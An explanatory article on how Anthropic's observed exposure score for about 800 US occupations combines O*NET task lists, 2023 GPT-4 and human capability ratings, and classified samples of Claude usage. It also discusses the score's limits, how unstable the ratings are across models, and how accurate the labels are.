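# How Anthropic's observed exposure measure combines AI capability ratings with Claude usage data

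## What observed exposure is and where it came from

Observed exposure is a score between 0 and 1 that estimates how much of an occupation's work people already do with a language model, an AI system that reads and writes text and computer code. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) introduced the score in *Labor market impacts of AI* and calculated it for about 800 US occupations. Both are economists at Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, and they count usage of Claude. They also call the score "coverage" and usually give it as a percentage. Computer programmers have the highest score, at 75%, while cooks, bartenders and lifeguards score zero.

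The two economists wanted to know which of the tasks that a language model could in theory speed up are "actually seeing automated usage in professional settings". Both parts of that question matter. Asking only what a model could do brings in a great many tasks for which hardly anyone uses one yet. Asking only what people do with Claude brings in hobbies and idle curiosity, which have little to do with anyone's job. A task therefore has to pass both tests before it adds anything to an occupation's score. (The score is a little broader than the question: work that a person does together with Claude also counts, at half the weight of work that the person hands over.)

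### Jobs as bundles of tasks

New technologies rarely do a whole job, so economists who study automation tend to treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks, where a task is a unit of work that produces something. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues write in *GPTs are GPTs* (2023) that many consider this task-based approach the standard framework for thinking about technology and labor. Earlier researchers used it to show that automation tends to displace people who do routine, repetitive work, and to explain part of the rise in US wage inequality.

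To apply the approach to AI, a researcher decides whether AI affects each task in an occupation, then averages the answers into one number for that occupation. For example, Massenkoff and McCrory count teachers as less exposed than people who can do their entire job remotely, because AI can grade homework but cannot manage a classroom.

The task lists come from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Its entry for *Secondary School Teachers, Except Special and Career/Technical Education* lists 32 tasks. A few consist largely of producing text, such as "Assign and grade class work and homework", preparing course outlines and writing reports on students. Many of the others require an adult to be present, such as keeping order, supervising field trips, monitoring the cafeteria and loading the buses. A single yes or no for the whole occupation would therefore be wrong either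 way. Suppose the tasks AI can help with fill a quarter of a teacher's week and each counts in full. The teacher's exposure is then 0.25, and it won't rise if AI gets better at grading, only if AI can help with other tasks.

Every later step in the calculation depends on these O\*NET lists. The Department of Labor pays for the database through a grant to the North Carolina Department of Commerce. O\*NET's classification has 1,016 occupational titles, and the database has detailed data on 923 of them. Much of that data comes from people who do the jobs and from occupational experts, according to O\*NET's *What's New?* (2026). The August 2026 release has 18,838 task statements. According to O\*NET's *Task Statements*, each one belongs to exactly one occupation, so similar work in two occupations appears as two separate entries. O\*NET marks a task as "core" if it is at least 67% relevant and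 has an average importance rating of at least 3.0, and as "supplemental" otherwise.

O\*NET revises its task lists over time. Eloundou and colleagues used an older release with 19,265 tasks, so some of their 2023 ratings probably won't match a current download. The lists also describe a typical member of an occupation, and real jobs vary. The same job could differ even between two schools in the same town. In *The Jagged Global Economy*, Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) apply a different set of occupation scores to 141 countries, and they concede that their method ignores differences between countries in what people in the same occupation do.

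Critics have more to say about the averaging, which treats every slice of a job as interchangeable, so moving from 10% to 20% coverage counts as much as moving from 90% to 100%. Murugan and colleagues note that two occupations with the same average may fare quite differently. AI might be able to run the exposed tasks in one occupation as a chain from end to end, while the other might have a task in the middle that AI cannot do and that holds up everything else.

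Massenkoff and McCrory know these objections and cite several of them. The economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb argue that some jobs fit an "O-ring" model, in which the value of the product depends on every step going right. Employment in such jobs might not change at all until AI has reached every task to some degree. David Autor and Neil Thompson look instead at which tasks remain after automation and how much expertise they require. Massenkoff and McCrory still use the plain average because it is simple and because they are interested in large impacts, which they assume will reach the occupations with the highest averages first. That seems a sensible place to start, but the score can't be used to test this assumption about how jobs work.

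### What "exposure" means

Economists use "exposure" more narrowly than people do in everyday speech, where it suggests danger. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) defines exposure measures by how much time workers would save with a new technology. Eloundou and colleagues count a task as exposed if access to a language model, or to software built on one, would at least halve the time a person needs to do it at the same quality. They state that their definition does not separate uses that help workers from uses that replace them.

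Exposure is not a forecast of job loss, mainly because employers can respond to the same productivity gain in different ways. Suppose AI lets an accountant finish a report in half the time. The employer might want twice as many reports, cut the price and find more clients, give the accountant harder work, or employ fewer accountants. The task's exposure is the same in every case. Murugan and colleagues write that exposure identifies where AI could plausibly raise productivity, "not which jobs will necessarily disappear".

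They also describe a real case in which workers at a large call center resolved 15% more issues per hour with an AI assistant, with larger gains for less experienced workers. If the number of calls stayed fixed, the center would need about 13% fewer hours of work. If it had been leaving customers on hold for lack of staff, it might need as many hours as before. An exposure score for call center agents would be the same in both cases.

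Eloundou and colleagues warn that social, economic and regulatory obstacles can prevent a technically possible speedup. Observed exposure partly addresses this problem by requiring evidence that people use Claude for the task. But it doesn't measure how employers respond, such as whether a team that uses Claude to write code then shrinks, grows or ships its product sooner.

So the programmers' 75% is roughly the share of their working time that goes to tasks that pass both tests, with a discount where people work alongside Claude. It doesn't measure the chance that a programmer will lose their job or the share of programming jobs that will vanish.

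Massenkoff and McCrory claim more for their score than Eloundou and colleagues claimed for theirs. They introduce it as a measure of "AI displacement risk", and they chose its components because they think those components predict effects on jobs. The clearest example is the extra weight they give to automated use, which is based on the idea that handing a task to a machine is more likely to replace labor than working on the task with one. This idea is plausible, but it is a hypothesis, and calling the score a measure of "risk" is justified only if high scores turn out to go with worse outcomes for workers. The headline of Axios' *Anthropic launches AI job destruction detector* (2026) went further and implied that the measure detects lost jobs, although the paper had found little sign of any.

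### The three data sources

Massenkoff and McCrory combine three sources:

- O\*NET supplies the occupations and their tasks.
- A rating that Eloundou and colleagues call β gives each task a 1 if a language model alone could halve the time it takes, 0.5 if the model would need added software, and 0 otherwise.
- The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports and datasets in which Anthropic sorts samples of Claude use by O\*NET task, shows which tasks people bring to Claude and how they go about them.

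Only O\*NET comes from a body with no stake in AI. *GPTs are GPTs* had four authors, three of whom had ties to OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and the Index is Anthropic's own. Massenkoff and McCrory note, however, that the method could incorporate usage data from elsewhere and cover other countries, so another AI company with comparable records could compute its own version.

### Publication and data

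Anthropic published the paper on its website on March 5, 2026. Four researchers from outside the company (Martha Gimbel, Anders Humlum, Evan Rose and Nathan Wilmers) had commented on earlier versions. Anthropic corrected a chart three days later, according to TechInformed. The chart shows how often people aged 22 to 25 start new jobs in the most exposed occupations and in those with zero exposure, and the original version swapped the two groups' labels. The chart illustrates the paper's one hint of an effect on employment, a slowdown in the hiring of young workers, so the error made the slowdown appear in the wrong group. The correction did not affect the exposure scores.

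Anthropic has published the scores for both single tasks and whole occupations. They are available with the rest of the Economic Index data on Hugging Face, a website where researchers share datasets and models, under a license that lets anyone reuse the data with credit (Anthropic, 2025). An outside economist can therefore average the task scores differently or compare the scores with employment records that Massenkoff and McCrory did not use. The release does not include the Claude conversations from which Anthropic derived the scores, so the economist cannot reanalyze them.

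### Why publish a method before the effects

Massenkoff and McCrory open with the poor record of past attempts to predict which jobs technology or trade would destroy. Economists often disagree even in hindsight, and they still argue over how many US jobs industrial robots eliminated and over the "China shock", the surge of Chinese imports in the early 2000s.

Massenkoff and McCrory say their framework is most useful when AI's effects are ambiguous. When COVID-19 arrived, unemployment jumped within weeks and left little room for other explanations. Effects that clear can be found without a refined index. Massenkoff and McCrory suspect that AI may be more like the internet or trade with China, whose effects built up slowly while recessions and trade policy moved the same statistics. Massenkoff told Axios that the China shock took years to show up clearly in the data.

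To deal with ambiguity, the researchers compare groups of workers. They rank occupations by exposure and check whether people in the most exposed occupations fare worse over time than people in occupations with no exposure. This comparison cancels out the effects of an ordinary recession that hits both groups equally. It would also cancel out any harm from AI that fell equally on everyone, which is a limitation of the design. In this comparison, the researchers use the exposure score only to assign workers to groups.

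A researcher who defines exposure after jobs have disappeared can choose, perhaps without noticing, the definition that best fits the losses. Publishing the definition first removes some of that freedom. Massenkoff and McCrory hope that laying the groundwork "before meaningful effects have emerged" will let them identify disruption more reliably than analysis after the fact would, and they plan to repeat the exercise periodically.

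The method stays the same, but the researchers intend to update the score with new usage data, and they suggest that someone could update the 2023 capability ratings as well. An occupation could therefore move from one group to another between updates. They acknowledge that every step involved judgment calls, such as how much use is enough to count, but report that the ranking of occupations barely changes under many alternative choices.

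The method probably predates any large effect of AI on US employment, but it may not predate the first small effects. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues had already reported in 2025 that employment was falling among workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations.

### A company measuring its own product

Anthropic sells Claude, and observed exposure rises when people use Claude for more kinds of work, so the company has a commercial interest in what its economists measure. It is unclear which way that interest would bias the results. Anthropic could use high scores to advertise how far Claude has spread, but a finding that few people have lost work might reassure customers and legislators.

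Anthropic's leaders also differ in what they stress about AI's economic effects. Axios describes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as among the most vocal in warning that AI could disrupt the economy. In July 2026 McCrory published a long essay arguing that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why ...*, noted the sharp tension between the two positions. This tension is some evidence that Anthropic's economists are not simply producing figures to support the company's public message.

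The open dataset is a firmer safeguard, but it covers only the later part of the calculation. Anthropic decides which conversations to sample, which O\*NET task each one belongs to, and whether the person was at work, and outsiders mostly have to trust those decisions. When it announced a tool for exploring the Index in July 2026, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that its data show how people use Claude and do not describe the whole labor market.

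## How tasks are rated for what a language model could do

The capability ratings in observed exposure date from early 2023, more than two years before the Claude usage that Massenkoff and McCrory combined them with. Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning, Pamela Mishkin and Daniel Rock wrote a rubric for sorting tasks. People and GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, both applied it to O\*NET's lists. *Science* published a short version of their paper in 2024.

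### The question and the three classes

The rubric describes a worker of average skill who has a laptop and the most powerful OpenAI language model of the day. The worker also has any software or equipment that the task description mentions, but no other physical tools. The rater decides whether the model could at least halve the time the task takes, at equivalent quality. Eloundou and colleagues consider quality equivalent if the recipient of the work would not notice or care that a model had helped.

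They admit the 50% threshold is somewhat arbitrary. They chose it partly because raters would find it easy to interpret, and set it high because they guessed real time savings would fall short of the estimates. When they labeled tasks themselves, the threshold roughly matched whether a model could do the core of a task or nearly all of it.

Each task goes into one of three classes, and the rubric includes worked examples:

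- E0, no exposure: the model cannot halve the time, or the quality would drop. One example is the factory inspector's task of adjusting, cleaning or repairing products to correct defects. More than half of that work requires hands.
- E1, direct exposure: the model can halve the time by itself, through an interface like ChatGPT. The example is a computer scientist applying theoretical expertise to create new technology, on the reasoning that a model can learn the theory in training and that the principles fit into a text prompt. Many computer scientists would probably find this label generous.
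- E2, exposure with added software: the model alone may not be enough, but it is easy to imagine software built on top of it that would be. The example is an allergist prescribing medication. A model can suggest diagnoses and write the prescription, but a person still has to make the final decision.

Raters could also use a fourth label, E3, for tasks that need a system that can read or create images. Eloundou and colleagues counted E3 tasks as E2 in all their analyses. The rubric's examples of E2 software include a tool that grades a batch of student essays, so the teacher's grading from the previous section would most naturally count as E2.

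### α, β and γ

The researchers turn the labels into three numbers. α counts only E1 tasks and serves as a lower bound on exposure. γ counts E1 and E2 tasks equally and serves as an upper bound. (The 2023 paper uses the symbol ζ for this one, but the published dataset has columns named alpha, beta and gamma, which Yu (2026), in *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?*, uses.) β is the midpoint:

β = α + ½(γ − α)

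| Class | α | γ | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| E0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| E2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The formula also applies to averages. If an occupation has ten equally weighted tasks, of which two are E1, four are E2 and four are E0, then α is 0.2, β is 0.4 and γ is 0.6. Across all occupations, the human ratings averaged 0.14 for α, 0.30 for β and 0.46 for γ.

Eloundou and colleagues gave E2 tasks a weight of 0.5 because companies would have to invest in extra software before those tasks got any faster. They did not measure this weight, or estimate how much the software would cost or how likely anyone was to build it. The weight represents neither a probability nor half the time saving.

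The weight makes a large difference because many tasks are in E2. In the *Science* version, Eloundou and colleagues estimate that about 1.8% of jobs could have more than half their tasks affected by a language model with a simple interface. Counting current and likely future software raises the share to just over 46%. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, argue that data cannot determine where an index should fall between these extremes, because that depends on how much unrealized potential its users want to count as exposure today.

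Observed exposure mostly avoids this problem because it uses β to decide whether a task is feasible, and a task with a β of 0.5 qualifies just as one with a β of 1 does. For the score itself, the important distinction is between E0 and all other ratings. The weight still affects any chart that compares β with observed exposure, including the one in Massenkoff and McCrory's paper.

### Who did the rating, and how far they agreed

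The human raters were the four researchers and a group of contractors who had already reviewed GPT model outputs for OpenAI. They knew the models well but did not come from a wide range of occupations. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that good labels would need people who do the jobs or know them in depth.

The human raters also mostly labeled groups of similar tasks rather than single tasks. O\*NET has 2,087 of these groups, called "detailed work activities", and the raters labeled them along with only a subset of the individual tasks, mostly without knowing which occupations were involved. For example, "Execute sales or other financial transactions" covers both a casino cashier who cashes checks in person and an online merchant who emails a confirmation, so one label cannot fit both well.

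GPT-4 rated every task together with its occupation, using a rubric that the researchers had reworded slightly so that its ratings would agree better with human ones. They treated the human ratings as their primary results, but later researchers have mostly used GPT-4's. Anthropic's measure also builds on the GPT-4 ratings, according to Mouchel and colleagues.

People and GPT-4 agreed on 80.8% of tasks for α, but each put only about 15% of tasks in E1, so two raters assigning that label at random at the same rate would agree about 75% of the time. The correlation between the two sets of α ratings was just 0.22, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For γ, they agreed on 82.1% of tasks, compared with about half for random raters, and the correlation was 0.65. People and GPT-4 therefore largely agreed on which tasks a model could help with at all, but hardly agreed on which it could help with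 unaided. This is fairly reassuring for observed exposure, because its gate relies only on whether a model could help at all.

GPT-4's ratings also varied with the wording of the rubric. When the researchers gave it a slightly reworded version, its β ratings matched the first set only 76% of the time, and the average for an occupation fell from 0.33 to 0.26.

Differences between human and GPT-4 ratings tended to involve tasks where many people would have to change their habits (such as negotiations), where rules or norms call for human judgment or empathy, or where older software already does the job.

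### How the ratings have aged

The rubric set limits on the imagined model that made sense in early 2023. The model could handle a task only if the relevant context fit into 2,000 words, or about four single-spaced pages. It had no information about the past year except what the user typed in. It worked only with text, so even reading a PDF counted as an image task.

Most of these limits are gone. Mouchel and colleagues, in their 2026 rubric, assume a standard chatbot that can browse the web, fill in forms, edit documents and spreadsheets, and manage email and calendars with the worker's permission. Summarizing a long report and looking up recent facts were E2 examples in 2023, and people now do both in an ordinary chat window.

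Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, tried to measure the change with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into one figure. They found that the best models in 2026 scored about 26% higher than GPT-4 did when Eloundou and colleagues made their ratings. Index scores can't be converted into numbers of tasks, so this doesn't mean that 26% more tasks are now feasible.

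The ratings date from 2023, so β is most likely too low. Many tasks that needed extra software then no longer do, and would now be rated 1 instead of 0.5. Raising those ratings wouldn't change observed exposure, because a rating of 0.5 is already enough for a task to count. Observed exposure would be affected if a model can now speed up a task that raters put in E0, because that task scores zero however much people use Claude for it.

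There are probably fewer of these. Much of the work in E0 is manual or requires someone to be present, and better language models have changed that work less. E2 also gave credit from the start for software that did not exist yet.

The usage data broadly support this. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (Steele and Cruz, 2026) reports that about 44% of tasks have a β below 0.5. Yet when Massenkoff and McCrory pooled four Economic Index reports, those tasks accounted for only 3% of Claude usage, while tasks with a β of 1 accounted for 68%. The gate therefore discards little of the observed usage. Some of that 3% may not reflect rating errors, because people can use Claude for a task without finishing it in half the time. But the share could rise as models improve, and even a small share of total usage could matter to a particular occupation.

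### A task rated feasible that Claude users don't bring

Ratings can also be too high. The O\*NET task "Authorize drug refills and provide prescription information to pharmacies" has a β of 1, but Massenkoff and McCrory had not observed Claude performing it. They still consider the rating correct because a language model could theoretically speed up the task. They suggest that legal constraints, software requirements and the need for human checks can keep people from using a model where it would save time. A clinic might also use another company's model inside its medical records software, which Anthropic's data would not show.

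Even as a theoretical rating, a β of 1 looks too high for authorizing a refill. Someone has to read the request, check the patient's record, decide whether the drug is still appropriate and reply to the pharmacy. A model alone could draft the reply quickly, but the rubric gives searching an organization's records as an example of E2. The allergist's prescription is another, because a person has to make the final decision. Both examples suggest a β of 0.5.

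The rating may be a mistake, but it doesn't affect observed exposure. The task would pass the gate with either rating, and it scores zero because few people, if any, use Claude for it. In general, the usage requirement corrects for ratings that are too generous, but if raters wrongly put a task in E0, no later step in the calculation corrects the error.

### Rating the tasks again in 2026

Mouchel and colleagues at MIT produced the most thorough update of the 2023 ratings. They had seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, rate all 18,796 tasks in a recent O\*NET release. They kept the 50% threshold and the E0 to E3 labels but replaced the imagined 2023 model with the 2026 chatbot described above.

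In the main version, each model also received up to five relevant passages from news articles and research abstracts, along with survey data on working conditions in the occupation. It had to split the task into two to five subtasks and base its label on those that take up most of the worker's time. The researchers then averaged the seven ratings. They also produced a second index that weights the models to fit Anthropic's data on Claude use.

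GPT-4 put 13.5% of tasks in E1, and six of the seven new models put more there, as one would expect after three years of progress. But GPT-4 put 41.4% of tasks in E2 or E3, while the new models put only 12% to 24% there. Together with the average score of 0.311, these figures imply that roughly 60% of the new labels are E0, compared with about 45% of GPT-4's.

The effect on the totals depends on the weight that E2 and E3 tasks receive. The table shows how many million US workers are in occupations with an average above 0.5:

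| Weight on E2 and E3 tasks | GPT-4 ratings, 2023 | New ratings, equal weights | New ratings, fitted to Claude use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

Both new indexes give a higher number of exposed workers than the 2023 ratings when the weight is 0, and a far lower number when it is 1. At the conventional weight of 0.5, one index gives a higher number than the 2023 ratings and the other a lower one.

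Scores for individual occupations changed much more. In the index fitted to Claude use, the score for general pediatricians fell from 0.48 to 0.05, and the score for court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21. Scores rose for paralegals, from 0.53 to 0.86, and for market research analysts, from 0.50 to 0.89.

Mouchel and colleagues changed the rubric, the raters and the prompt together, so these changes can't be read as three years of AI progress. When they removed the passages, the survey data and the subtask instructions from the prompt, the average task score rose from 0.311 to 0.465, well above the 0.348 that GPT-4 gave in 2023. The same seven models, given the same definition of a 2026 chatbot, therefore rated average exposure below or above the 2023 figure depending on what else was in the prompt. The raters were fairly small models judging what larger ones can do, which may have made their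 ratings conservative, and no outside group of people has validated the labels.

The new ratings would also be awkward to use as a gate for observed exposure. Of the 1,288 tasks Mouchel and colleagues examined that have a positive score in Anthropic's data, their equally weighted index puts 159 in E0. Most of the mismatches in their data are tasks that include some drafting or paperwork but consist mainly of slower work. People use Claude for the paperwork, but that doesn't halve the time for the whole task. Using these ratings as a gate would therefore remove about one in eight of the tasks that now count, even with no drop in Claude usage.

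### Ratings that depend on the rater

A simpler way to update the ratings would be to have a newer model apply the 2023 rubric. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, tried this with three newer models and found that average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6 and that agreement on identical tasks was as low as 57%.

Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* compared exposure ratings from ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. The average share of a job's tasks rated as exposed ranged from 14% to 51%, depending on the model. One model rated 3% of occupations as high risk, while another rated 51% that way. The models' rankings of occupations barely correlated. For instance, accountants were highly exposed in Claude's ratings but much less so in Gemini's.

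This is a serious problem for researchers who use the ratings to study employment. Yin and colleagues ran the same analysis of job outcomes with each model's ratings. For individual workers, the size of the estimated effect varied by a factor of 2.4. For counties, the estimate ranged from a significant negative effect to an insignificant positive one.

The models agreed most on purely physical and purely linguistic work, as Lund and colleagues note. The largest disagreements were over supervisory roles and jobs that mix thinking with physical work. Lund and colleagues suspect that the rubric is calibrated to GPT-4. This seems plausible, since the instructions assume a model that can read only 2,000 words, and a 2026 model has to either rate tasks under that limit or ignore part of the instructions.

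*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) uses a different rubric, rating tasks by whether an AI system could learn them through reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. The choice of rating model also changed the level of exposure under this rubric, but the broad relationship with earlier exposure measures held whichever model did the rating.

Yin and colleagues call the whole approach circular because the technology under study is also used to measure its own reach. They warn that rerunning an old rubric with a new model introduces a systematic bias relative to the original scores, and they recommend that any study using AI-generated ratings report results from several models. For observed exposure, that would mean applying the gate with several sets of labels and reporting which occupations' scores change. The programmers' score would probably change little, since writing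 code is one of the rubric's examples of E1. Scores for managers and nurses seem more likely to change, because their work mixes paperwork with supervision or physical care.

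## How Claude conversations become records of work tasks

Suppose a programmer at an online store asks Claude to write a function that checks whether a postal code is valid. This request can count toward the programmers' score only if it appears in one of Anthropic's samples. Claude, acting as a classifier, must then match it to an O\*NET task, label it as work, and label how the programmer and Claude shared the job. Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) described most of this procedure in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, the first Economic Index paper, and Anthropic has since changed parts of it.

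### Sampling conversations without reading them

Handa's team matched tasks to a million conversations from one week in December 2024, all from Free and Pro accounts on Claude.ai, the website and app where people chat with Claude. In *Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) added a million records from Anthropic's first-party API, which businesses and developers use to build Claude into their own software. An API (application programming interface) lets one program send requests to another, and "first-party" means the requests go directly to Anthropic.

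The samples from both channels leave out some business use. The first Claude.ai sample excluded Team and Enterprise accounts, which companies buy for their staff. The August 2025 sample again covered only Free and Pro accounts, and the November 2025 sample added only Max, a more expensive individual plan. The programmer's request could therefore appear in the chat data only if she used an individual account. The API sample came from customers who make up about half of first-party API use.

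Anthropic samples conversations rather than people, so someone who starts ten short conversations counts ten times as much as someone who has a single long one. This could inflate the figures for programmers, who might fix one bug over several conversations. Handa and colleagues checked this by counting accounts instead, and found that the distribution of use across broad occupational categories hardly changed.

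To protect users' privacy, Anthropic analyzes the samples with Clio, a system for finding patterns in millions of conversations without having people read them, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues introduced in *Clio* (2024). *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from Clio's output, describes how Clio normally works. Claude writes a short description of each conversation without personal details. Clio groups similar descriptions and discards small groups. Claude then grades a summary of each remaining group from 1 to 5 for how well it protects privacy.

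For the Economic Index, Anthropic groups conversations by O\*NET task, using a list of tasks it sets in advance. It drops any task with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than five user accounts, which protects privacy and removes some statistical noise.

### Choosing one task from nearly 20,000

In the original procedure, a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, first classifies whether or not a conversation "possibly" involves an occupational task. This criterion is broad enough that a conversation in which someone plans their own diet can meet it.

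Claude then has to choose a task, but the full list was too long to fit into the model's input, so Handa and colleagues had Claude arrange the 19,530 task statements into a tree, with 12 broad headings at the top and 474 narrower ones in the middle. For each conversation, Claude picks a broad heading, then a narrower heading under it, then a single task. The second and third choices involve about 40 options each on average. The postal code request might go from information technology to software development to a task about writing programs. If Claude picks the wrong broad heading, the mistake is hard to recover from because Claude never sees the tasks under the other headings.

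Claude has to pick exactly one task, even if the conversation covers several. Handa's team also tried allowing up to three tasks and got similar results.

A harder problem is that many O\*NET tasks are nearly identical. Two, for example, involve modifying existing software to correct errors. Anthropic reported that by August 2025 one had risen from 2.5% to 3.8% of Claude.ai use while the other had fallen from 4.8% to 2.7%. This was probably because Anthropic had switched to a newer model for classification, which divided the same kind of request differently, and not because people's needs had changed.

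Massenkoff and McCrory deal with this by splitting the counts across tasks with very similar meanings. If Claude assigned 300 conversations to one of two such tasks and none to the other, an even split would give each 150. This way, which occupation gets credit doesn't depend on the classifier's arbitrary choice between the tasks. But the split can also give credit to an occupation whose members never used Claude for the task.

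### Separating work from other use

The first paper's data included conversations outside paid work. Of the conversations left after the screening question, 23% were not for work, but most of these still resembled a job task. Planning a vacation, for instance, matched the tasks of travel agents.

Observed exposure counts only work-related use. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) introduced the current label, using Claude to sort the November sample into work, coursework and personal use. On Claude.ai, 46% of conversations were for work, 19% for coursework and 35% for personal use. In the API data, 74% of records were for work. Part of the drop in work use since the first paper arises because the earlier figure covered only conversations that had passed the screen.

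Steele and Cruz note that the August data release did not separate out workplace use. Outside researchers therefore can't reproduce the work filter from that release alone.

The filter makes sense for measuring how workers use AI, but it misses one way AI could affect their jobs. When a traveler plans a trip with Claude instead of paying a travel agent, the agent loses business, but the conversation counts as personal.

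### Automation and augmentation

Claude also labels each conversation with one of five patterns of collaboration. Anthropic groups two of them as automation, in which Claude carries out the task with little human involvement, and three as augmentation, in which the user and Claude work on it together or the user learns from Claude. The programmer's postal code function could involve any of the five:

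| Pattern | Group | What the user does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | Automation | Hands over the whole task with little further discussion | Asks for the function and takes the result |
| Feedback loop | Automation | Mainly reports what happened when they tried Claude's output | Pastes in each error message until the function runs |
| Task iteration | Augmentation | Refines Claude's output over several turns | Asks Claude to accept Canadian codes too, then to simplify the code |
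| Learning | Augmentation | Asks for an explanation instead of finished work | Asks how programs recognize a valid postal code |
| Validation | Augmentation | Asks Claude to check their own work | Writes the function herself and asks Claude to look for mistakes |

If a conversation contains several patterns, Claude picks the most frequent one. It can answer "None" when the pattern is unclear. About 3% of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025 fell into neither group.

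The groups are less distinct than they look in the table, because the labels are based only on what appears in the conversation. Suppose the programmer asks for the function in a single message, copies Claude's code into her editor, reads every line and rewrites two of them. The conversation contains only her request and Claude's answer, so the label would be directive and the work would count as automation, even though most people would say that she and Claude wrote the function together.

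If she had instead typed her two corrections into the chat, the label would probably be task iteration, which is augmentation. If she had run the function and pasted in the error messages, the label would be feedback loop, which is automation again, even though she did all the testing. Her effort is similar each time, but the label depends mostly on how much of it appears in the chat and in what form.

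Handa and colleagues suspect that the true share of augmentation is higher than the 57% they found, because users may edit Claude's answers elsewhere. This matters for observed exposure, which gives more weight to automated use.

Automation also differs from autonomy, which is how many decisions the user leaves to Claude. Appel and colleagues point out that asking for a paragraph in French is highly automated but leaves Claude little to decide. A high automation share therefore doesn't show that people trust Claude with difficult judgments.

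### Why automation is more common in the API

Steele and Cruz report that about 40% of Claude.ai requests and 70% of API requests in August 2025 counted as automation. Anthropic reports 49% and 77% for the same month. The difference probably comes from how Steele and Cruz add up the published task records, from which Anthropic withholds small counts. In both sets of figures, the automated share is roughly 30 percentage points higher for the API.

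The main reason is that the requests come from software. The online store might have a program that sends every customer complaint to Claude and passes the reply straight to the customer, so nobody is there to ask for a second draft or an explanation. Anthropic found that automation was more common than augmentation for 97% of tasks in the API data, compared with 47% on Claude.ai.

The way Anthropic records API use may add to the difference. An API record is one prompt and one response, with no link to earlier requests. If a developer refines a result over six requests, the sample might contain only one of them, and that one could look like a task handed over in full. On Claude.ai, the classifier processes the whole conversation. Some API use that counts as automation may therefore be collaboration, though this seems unlikely to explain the whole difference.

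### The samples behind observed exposure

Massenkoff and McCrory use the August and November 2025 samples. Each has about a million Claude.ai conversations and a million API records. The Claude.ai conversations come from August 4 to 11 and November 13 to 20.

Most tasks have no recorded use, even in samples of this size. In the August data, Steele and Cruz counted 1,909,132 requests across both channels, but 15,229 of the 17,659 O\*NET tasks in their analysis (about 86%) had no recorded requests.

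Some of those tasks did occur, but too rarely for Anthropic to report them. The 220 least-used tasks with any recorded use averaged 16 requests each, just above the reporting minimum of 15, so others probably fell just below it. Massenkoff and McCrory list the treatment of such tasks among their judgment calls, particularly when the tasks closely resemble common ones.

A few tasks account for much of Claude's use. In November, the ten most common tasks made up 24% of Claude.ai conversations and 32% of API records. Correcting errors in software alone accounted for one in ten API records.

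A single week can also be unrepresentative. Anthropic (2026) reported that tax-related conversations in the US were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Neither of the weeks sampled for observed exposure falls in the spring tax season, so the measure may understate how much tax preparers use Claude. The August week also falls during most American teachers' summer vacation, but the November week does not.

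### What a record does not reveal

A record shows what someone asked for, but not their job. A question about nutrition could come from a dietitian or from someone trying to lose weight. The work label removes many of the personal questions, but the user's job is still unknown.

Anthropic later surveyed Claude users and linked the answers of about 9,700 of them to their usage. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions. Managers probably use Claude for other tasks, such as writing code or drafting documents, and in the Index that use counts toward programmers or writers. The programmers' score therefore reflects how much people use Claude for programming tasks, including people who aren't programmers.

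Several occupations can also have a task with the same wording, and the classifier matches conversations to wording. When Handa and colleagues measured use by occupation, they divided such a task's conversations equally among those occupations, so an occupation with a million workers would get the same share as one with a thousand.

A request also does not prove that anyone completed any work. Anthropic can't see whether the programmer used the function, fixed it or threw it away. In the November sample, Claude judged that it had succeeded in 67% of Claude.ai conversations and 49% of API records. Observed exposure does not use these self-assessments, so an API request that fails can count as much as one that succeeds.

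Even a successful answer may save a worker little time. Appel and colleagues give the example of a conversation that matches a teacher's task of giving a lecture. Claude might explain the subject well, but it's unclear whether the teacher would spend less time lecturing. The amount of work behind a record also varies. A debugging request might involve fixing a small error in a single function or rebuilding a large program.

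### How accurate the labels are

In the most concrete published check, by Handa and colleagues, reviewers judged whether Claude had assigned each of 150 conversations to an acceptable task. The broad heading was acceptable in 95.3% of cases, the narrower heading in 91.3% and the task itself in 86%. In a separate check of 150 conversations, reviewers agreed with the assigned collaboration pattern 90.7% of the time.

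These results are good for such a long list of tasks, but they come from a small and unusual sample. To respect users' privacy, the researchers used only conversations that users had submitted feedback on, and these probably differ from ordinary ones. With 150 examples, sampling error alone could plausibly put the true figure for tasks anywhere from 80% to 92%. "Acceptable" is also a loose standard when several O\*NET tasks describe nearly the same work.

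Even an error rate of 14% could matter for rare tasks. It would mean 140,000 wrong assignments for every million conversations that Claude matched to a task, and a task needs only 15 conversations to appear in the data. A few misassigned conversations could therefore make it look as if people use Claude for a task when they don't. Most errors probably involve similar tasks, so they would mainly affect the results for related occupations.

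The researchers also tested their method by sorting about 2.8 million conversations into clusters and assigning whole clusters to tasks. The results correlated with those of the original method at 0.95 or higher for broad occupational categories, but the correlation fell as low as 0.70 for individual occupations and 0.47 for individual tasks. Some of the disagreement comes from near-duplicate tasks and from treating a whole cluster as one kind of request. Still, observed exposure starts from individual tasks, where the two methods agree least. Averaging tasks into occupations should cancel out some of the errors.

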